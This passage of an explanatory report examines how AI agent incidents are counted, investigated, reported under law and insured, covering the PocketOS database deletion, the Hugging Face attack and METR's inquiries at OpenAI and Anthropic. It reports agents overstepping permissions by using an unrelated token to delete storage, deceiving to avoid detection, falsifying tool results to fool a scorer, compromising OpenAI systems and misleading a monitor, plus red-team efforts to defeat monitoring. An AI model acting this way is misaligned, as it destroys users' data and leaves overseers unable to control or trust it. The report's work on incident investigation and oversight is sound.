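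Underreporting also affects the total. Halamish and Tokarev expect that companies rarely report leaked secrets or excessive permissions, because they can fix these problems quietly or may never notice them. The true number of accidents could therefore be far above 188, even if some of the 188 cases do not belong in the count.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a narrower scope, covering only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It listed 44 as of June 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the two scales used to score each case. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its bounds, and deception is what it did to avoid detection. An accidental mix-up between a live database and a test one would not qualify for the list.

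Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR picked its 18 as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions, so they are not a random sample. Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) supplied 21 of the public cases, almost half of all the incidents. Ranking developers by this list would mainly measure how much each one discloses. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score severity within broad tiers, and seven of the cases involved that model.

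METR found that 25 of the 44 incidents combined overreach with deception, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, an agent that successfully erased its traces would be unlikely to end up in the collection. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much worse incidents or not reported them.

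### The missing number of safe runs

These collections count accidents, but nobody records how many agent runs went well across the companies that use agents, so the risk per run cannot be calculated from these counts. If companies had run 10 million agent tasks in the period Halamish and Tokarev studied, 188 accidents would be about one in 53,000 tasks, compared with about one in 53 million if they had run 10 billion.

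The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. If use grew as fast as the number of accidents, each run was no more dangerous than before. People may also have become more willing to post about such accidents after seeing the attention others received.

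Comparing agents with human staff requires counting the changes each group made as well as the outages it caused. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's live systems and cause two outages, while employees make 100,000 changes and cause 40. Employees cause 20 times as many outages, but the agents' outage rate is five times as high (0.2% against 0.04%). Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it without these counts, which Amazon probably has the logs to work out. A fair comparison would also have to match the difficulty of the changes, since a company might give its agents only the easy ones.

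In its own evaluations, METR can count the runs without cheating as well as those with it, so it could calculate how often agents cheat under test conditions. But that rate would be a poor guide to how often a coding agent deletes a customer's database.

### Agent failure or access-control failure

Amazon treats the Kiro outage as a failure of access control in which the AI was incidental. NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in managing the identities that software uses to log in, interprets Cyera's figures similarly. Experts quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* described the PocketOS deletion as a warning about identity security, and The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, blamed all-powerful tokens. The practical case for this view is strong, because narrower permissions, separate databases and delayed deletions are familiar measures, and some combination of them would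 have prevented each of the well-documented accidents or reduced the damage.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* takes the other side. It argues that an agent's helpfulness, combined with real access, causes a distinct kind of failure that security frameworks built around attackers tend to miss. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for agents mentions the Replit and Gemini CLI accidents under "Rogue Agents", but Cyera considers these edge cases within a scheme that still assumes an adversary. Both companies have a commercial interest in their position, since Cyera benefits if companies see a new kind of danger and Amazon sells Kiro.

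Amazon's claim that any developer tool could have caused the same problem is only partly convincing. An ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but only if somebody had written the deletion into it. The token at PocketOS did no known harm until an agent searched for one. An employee with a mismatched credential would be unlikely to use a token meant for web domains to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab similarly writes that the link between request and action is looser with an agent than with a person typing commands.

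Restricting permissions also cannot solve the problem when the job requires dangerous ones. The developer in July 2026 wanted the agent to repair a database's structure, so the agent needed permission to change that structure. It could have practised on a copy, but eventually someone has to apply the repair to the live database, and the result depends on the judgement of whoever applies it.

Most of these accidents happened only because the agent both made a poor choice and had the access to carry it out. A company should usually fix the access first, since it can narrow a token's permissions in minutes and test the result, but it can't retrain a model that it rents. It should still record the agent's poor choice. If companies record every such accident as user error, buyers will never learn whether one model deletes things more readily than another.

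Vendors or researchers could measure this difference directly by building a copy of the PocketOS staging environment, leaving a powerful token in an unrelated file, and giving several models the same mismatched credential to fix. If nearly all of them used the token to delete the volume, choosing a different model would offer little protection. If one model did so far more often than the rest, access control would be only part of the explanation.

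## Who investigates, who must be told and what changes afterwards

A company that suffers damage from an AI agent usually has only part of the evidence. Other companies have the rest, and they may have no duty to share it or even to report the incident.

### How the evidence is divided

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The raw reasoning, the exact model version, the training history | What the agent's calls did to a customer's systems |
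| Scaffold vendor | How the software assembled the context, the tool calls and results, any approvals | The model's training, and often its raw reasoning |
| Deploying company | The task, the permissions, its own systems before and after | The raw reasoning, or whether other customers had the same accident |
| Outside victim | The harm, the credentials and network addresses used | Who ran the agent, what its task was and what it wrote |

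The tool's provider can be a further party, as Railway was at PocketOS.

Suppose one version of a model wrongly deletes data at three companies in a month. Each company sees a single accident and may blame its own settings. Only the developer or the scaffold vendor could notice all three, and only if the companies report them.

A deploying company can set in its contracts how long vendors keep records and how quickly they hand them over, but an outside victim has no such contract. Hugging Face could not have forced OpenAI to produce transcripts without going to court, and at first it did not know that OpenAI was the company to ask. An outside victim should write to every company whose systems appear in its logs and ask them to preserve their records, which may be deleted before anyone identifies the operator.

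### Three investigators and six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the main example of a developer letting outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then invited them back for two more two-day visits. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment apart from the free model credits used for the analysis.

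The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the hacking test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July.

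Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and how good its investigation and repairs were. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR could describe the terms of the work. METR stated at the start of its report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main research model. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

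Critics thought the team far too small and the questions far too narrow. They objected that nobody from outside had examined how agents became administrators of OpenAI's systems, and that the investigators could neither query the main model nor run experiments on it. Some did not consider the inquiry independent, because OpenAI controlled the access, could redact the text and would decide whether to invite anyone next time. They wanted the kind of access that air accident investigators have, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not offer it.

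The size of the team was probably a smaller problem than the investigation's narrow scope. OpenAI extended the work twice after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and both extensions led to major revisions. But the investigation left out questions from a list METR had published for such inquiries on 28 July: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. Anyone judging whether it could happen again would need those answers.

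METR had already responded to this kind of criticism in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from calling in outside investigators after the next incident. The investigators admitted that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their conclusions.

That is a fair defence of taking part, since OpenAI could have refused and left the public with only its own account. But it also supports much of the critics' case, because readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not needed another invitation. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove most of the pressure to soften a report.

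OpenAI's own report did not fill the gaps. Forlini notes that the 37-page report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, welcomed the report's practical security measures but found little reflection on decision-making or safety culture. This is a serious omission because the decision on 27 June to let the run continue did as much to allow the attack as any software flaw.

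### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents in its own hacking tests is broader than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic promised transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and said its employees could share confidential information with the investigators. METR can therefore look for a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI.

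The agreement has already been useful. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained its fourth incident, and the company found them while assembling material for METR.

METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. If the eight weeks began in September, when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended by late November unless the two sides extended them. METR's list of updates had no report on these incidents as of 23 November, but the list is weak evidence because it omits the August report on the Hugging Face attack, which METR did publish.

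More has come out about AISI's incident. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it detected the activity. But the detailed accounts so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built a model involved in it. METR's list had no report on that incident either.

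### What a right to redact can cost

Two other METR reviews at Anthropic suggest that a company's formal powers over a review don't reliably predict how much the public learns. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document. The terms let Anthropic redact or veto the review, but it removed nothing.

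Anthropic later promised evaluators better terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors.

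The difference is probably because the October team saw far more secrets. Investigators with deeper access tend to reach better-founded conclusions, but outsiders are less able to check them. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every incident report written under similar terms should include such a table.

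In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that this isn't enough. Cotra says that the science of losing control of AI has no settled methods, and that companies rarely make standardised claims an auditor could confirm or refute. A financial auditor can work in private because outsiders know which rules the auditor applied. But other researchers might dispute an investigator's judgement that a model "rationalised" an attack, so they need to see the transcript. Anthropic's release of the full Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident is therefore more valuable than another expert's summary of it.

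In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to those they assess, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses the social ties and says that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline an audit.

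The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Still, the discovery of the fourth incident suggests that even a voluntary review can change what a company learns about itself.

Giving outsiders access to evidence also creates another place it can leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Still, an investigator who holds transcripts containing working attack methods needs security close to the developer's own.

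### Who must be told by law

The AI laws that require incident reports mostly concern severe harm or particular kinds of system. As of December 2026, the main rules are these:

| Rule | Status | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
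| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use, voluntary | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

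Article 73 requires the provider, normally the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A "serious incident" leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The table gives the maximum time allowed for reporting, counted from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows.

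The same article requires the provider to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Copying a transcript or replaying it on a separate machine does not alter the system. Rewriting the system prompt to see whether the harm recurs could break the rule if the company does this on its only copy of the system. The wording covers investigation but does not clearly cover emergency containment, so a responder who has to reset an agent's memory to stop ongoing harm should copy the memory, send a short first report and record the time of each step.

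Article 73 will apply to few systems until the main duties for high-risk systems take effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay also covers a rule that will help preserve evidence by requiring providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

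Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Its deadlines for the first report run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code asks for much of what an investigation would produce, including the chain of events, the harm, a root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses.

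California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single event contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The second and third are loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, if either leads to death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. New York's law, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions but has a shorter reporting deadline.

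### Would any of them cover a deleted database?

None of these rules would ordinarily cover an agent that deletes a customer's database. A coding agent at a company that makes car rental software is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, whose list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The loss would be far below California's $1 billion threshold, and nobody was hurt. The EU's code comes closest, since a large and permanent loss of data might count as serious harm to property. But the model's developer would first have to hear about the deletion, and would probably not consider it serious if someone restored the data.

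In Europe, the law most likely to apply is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not mention AI agents. It counts the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach, even if no outsider sees the data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A software company that stores bookings for rental firms must tell those firms of a breach without undue delay. US state laws on data breaches mostly concern unauthorised access to personal information, so an American company could often delete and restore the same records without having to tell any authority.

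The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. It caused no deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so California would probably require a report only if the attack counted as deception of the developer. Agents falsified tool results, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that subverted OpenAI's controls. If it did, OpenAI's 15 days to report it would have started around 20 July. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders may never learn how the company interpreted its duty.

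These thresholds make some sense, because an authority that received reports of every minor accident would have little time for the worst ones. But they exclude the accidents that are common enough to study statistically. Trout and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST for the rest. A company that lost data and then restored it could then report the incident without publicity.

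### Finding the cause without assigning blame

The proposed database is modeled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

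Aviation also separates accident investigations from legal claims. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, litigants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to the board's investigations, but the board can compel evidence and writes the conclusions itself.

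This approach would help with agents because every party currently has a reason to describe the cause in its own favour. Amazon's explanation of "user error" may be accurate, but a company that expected blame would write the same thing. An engineer who approved a destructive command would be more willing to explain what the approval screen showed if they could not be fired for the answer.

One good objection to copying aviation, however, is that it could be unfair to victims. A passenger's family can sue using the factual evidence from a crash even though the board's report is inadmissible, and wreckage is hard to hide. Somebody harmed by an AI agent may have no evidence apart from the developer's logs. If those logs went only to a confidential inquiry, the confidentiality would protect the developer from liability as well as blame. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting the investigators'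 opinions but letting victims use the underlying records.

Accident investigations may also be too slow for agents. Investigators following Annex 13 aim to publish a final report within 12 months, by which time a developer may have retired the model. Aviation also has standard flight recorders, a small number of aircraft types and a regulator that can ground a fleet, whereas agents run on thousands of combinations of models, scaffolds and tools. An accident board could not investigate every incident, but it could take the few worst each year and leave the rest to companies using a common format.

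### What a useful review contains

A review should let a reader who was not involved check its conclusions and see who will fix what. It needs a timeline, the evidence for each important step and a plain statement of what is missing. It should also name the product, the exact model version and the agent's permissions. If the investigators inferred a motive, the review should include the passage or experiment they based it on.

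The findings become more useful when each has its own repair and a later test. For the PocketOS deletion, that part of the review might look like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Repair | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used a token unrelated to its task | The transcript and the file where it found the token | Remove keys from files the agent can read | Search its workspace for working keys every month |
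| The token could delete storage | The provider's record of its permissions | Issue a narrower token | Use the token to try to delete a disposable volume |
| The API deleted the volume at once, although the dashboard waited 48 hours | The provider's logs and documentation | Apply the delay to both, as Railway has done | Delete a disposable volume through the API, then restore it the next day |
| The company could restore only a three-month-old copy by itself | Backup records | Make a daily copy with another provider | Restore that copy every quarter |

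These four findings lead to repairs that would work with a different agent, whereas a review that stopped at "the agent disobeyed its instructions" would lead only to advice to write better instructions. The repairs fall to two companies, because Railway controls the API where the delay would be added and PocketOS controls the files that contained a key.

The format also makes omissions easier to spot. A table for the Hugging Face attack would need a row for the 27 June decision to let the run continue, with the reasons the on-call staff gave at the time. The repair column would list OpenAI's new rule for pausing suspicious runs, and an unannounced drill would test that rule.

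### What insurers want to know

An insurer needs to know the cause because it can determine whether the insurer pays and how much. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet price, such as those from failures of an upstream model provider. A customer usually has an incentive to blame the vendor, but under such a policy it could gain from a finding that its own settings were at fault, while the insurer would gain from a finding that the model was.

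The cause also determines whether several losses count as one event. Suppose a company has ten agent accidents in a year, each costing $150,000, and pays the first $100,000 of every event itself. If the accidents are separate, the insurer owes $500,000. If they all result from one faulty model update and the policy treats them as a single event, the insurer owes $1.4 million, assuming the policy's limit is that high. Leaving the model version out of an incident report could make it impossible to establish which amount is owed.

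Insurers worry even more about one fault affecting many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could lead to claims from thousands of companies in the same week. To anticipate this, insurers would have to compare reports from different customers, so the proposal includes standard templates and a shared incident database. It cites as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used it to improve medical practice, helping to reduce deaths sharply.

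Lawyers sometimes advise companies against writing down the cause of an accident in case an opponent obtains the record. Insurers could overcome this obstacle by requiring forensic reports for major claims. The same proposal would have insurers approve panels of technical responders in advance. But an investigator who depends on an insurer for work has much the same problem as one who depends on a developer for access, so customers should be able to choose from several firms on the panel and see the full report. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, but the recommendation to record causes consistently is still sound.

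### Whether anyone checked the repairs

Companies are quicker to announce repairs than to publish evidence that the repairs work. OpenAI's first repair in July failed within a day, which is a good reason not to accept a list of changes as proof that a problem is fixed.

METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. The finding makes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor would have caught the July attack less reassuring. The exercise did not test whether the new network barriers would hold or whether staff would pause a run on a weekend.

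Anthropic tested its defences against its incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The misuse filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Anthropic also published one failure, the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled. These tests have the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the company already knew what to look for. Anthropic has since added a broken exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release testing, and accepts that other gaps probably remain.

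The main evidence for AISI's changes is its own announcement, and the main evidence for repairs after everyday accidents is the vendors' descriptions of them. Customers can test many of these repairs themselves, as with the disposable volume, and should repeat the tests after major updates.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, keeps a public record of each safety recommendation and whether the response was acceptable. The transport secretary has to reply to recommendations within 90 days. The AI Incident Database could similarly add two fields to each entry, one for the repair the company promised and one for the date when someone outside the company last tested it.
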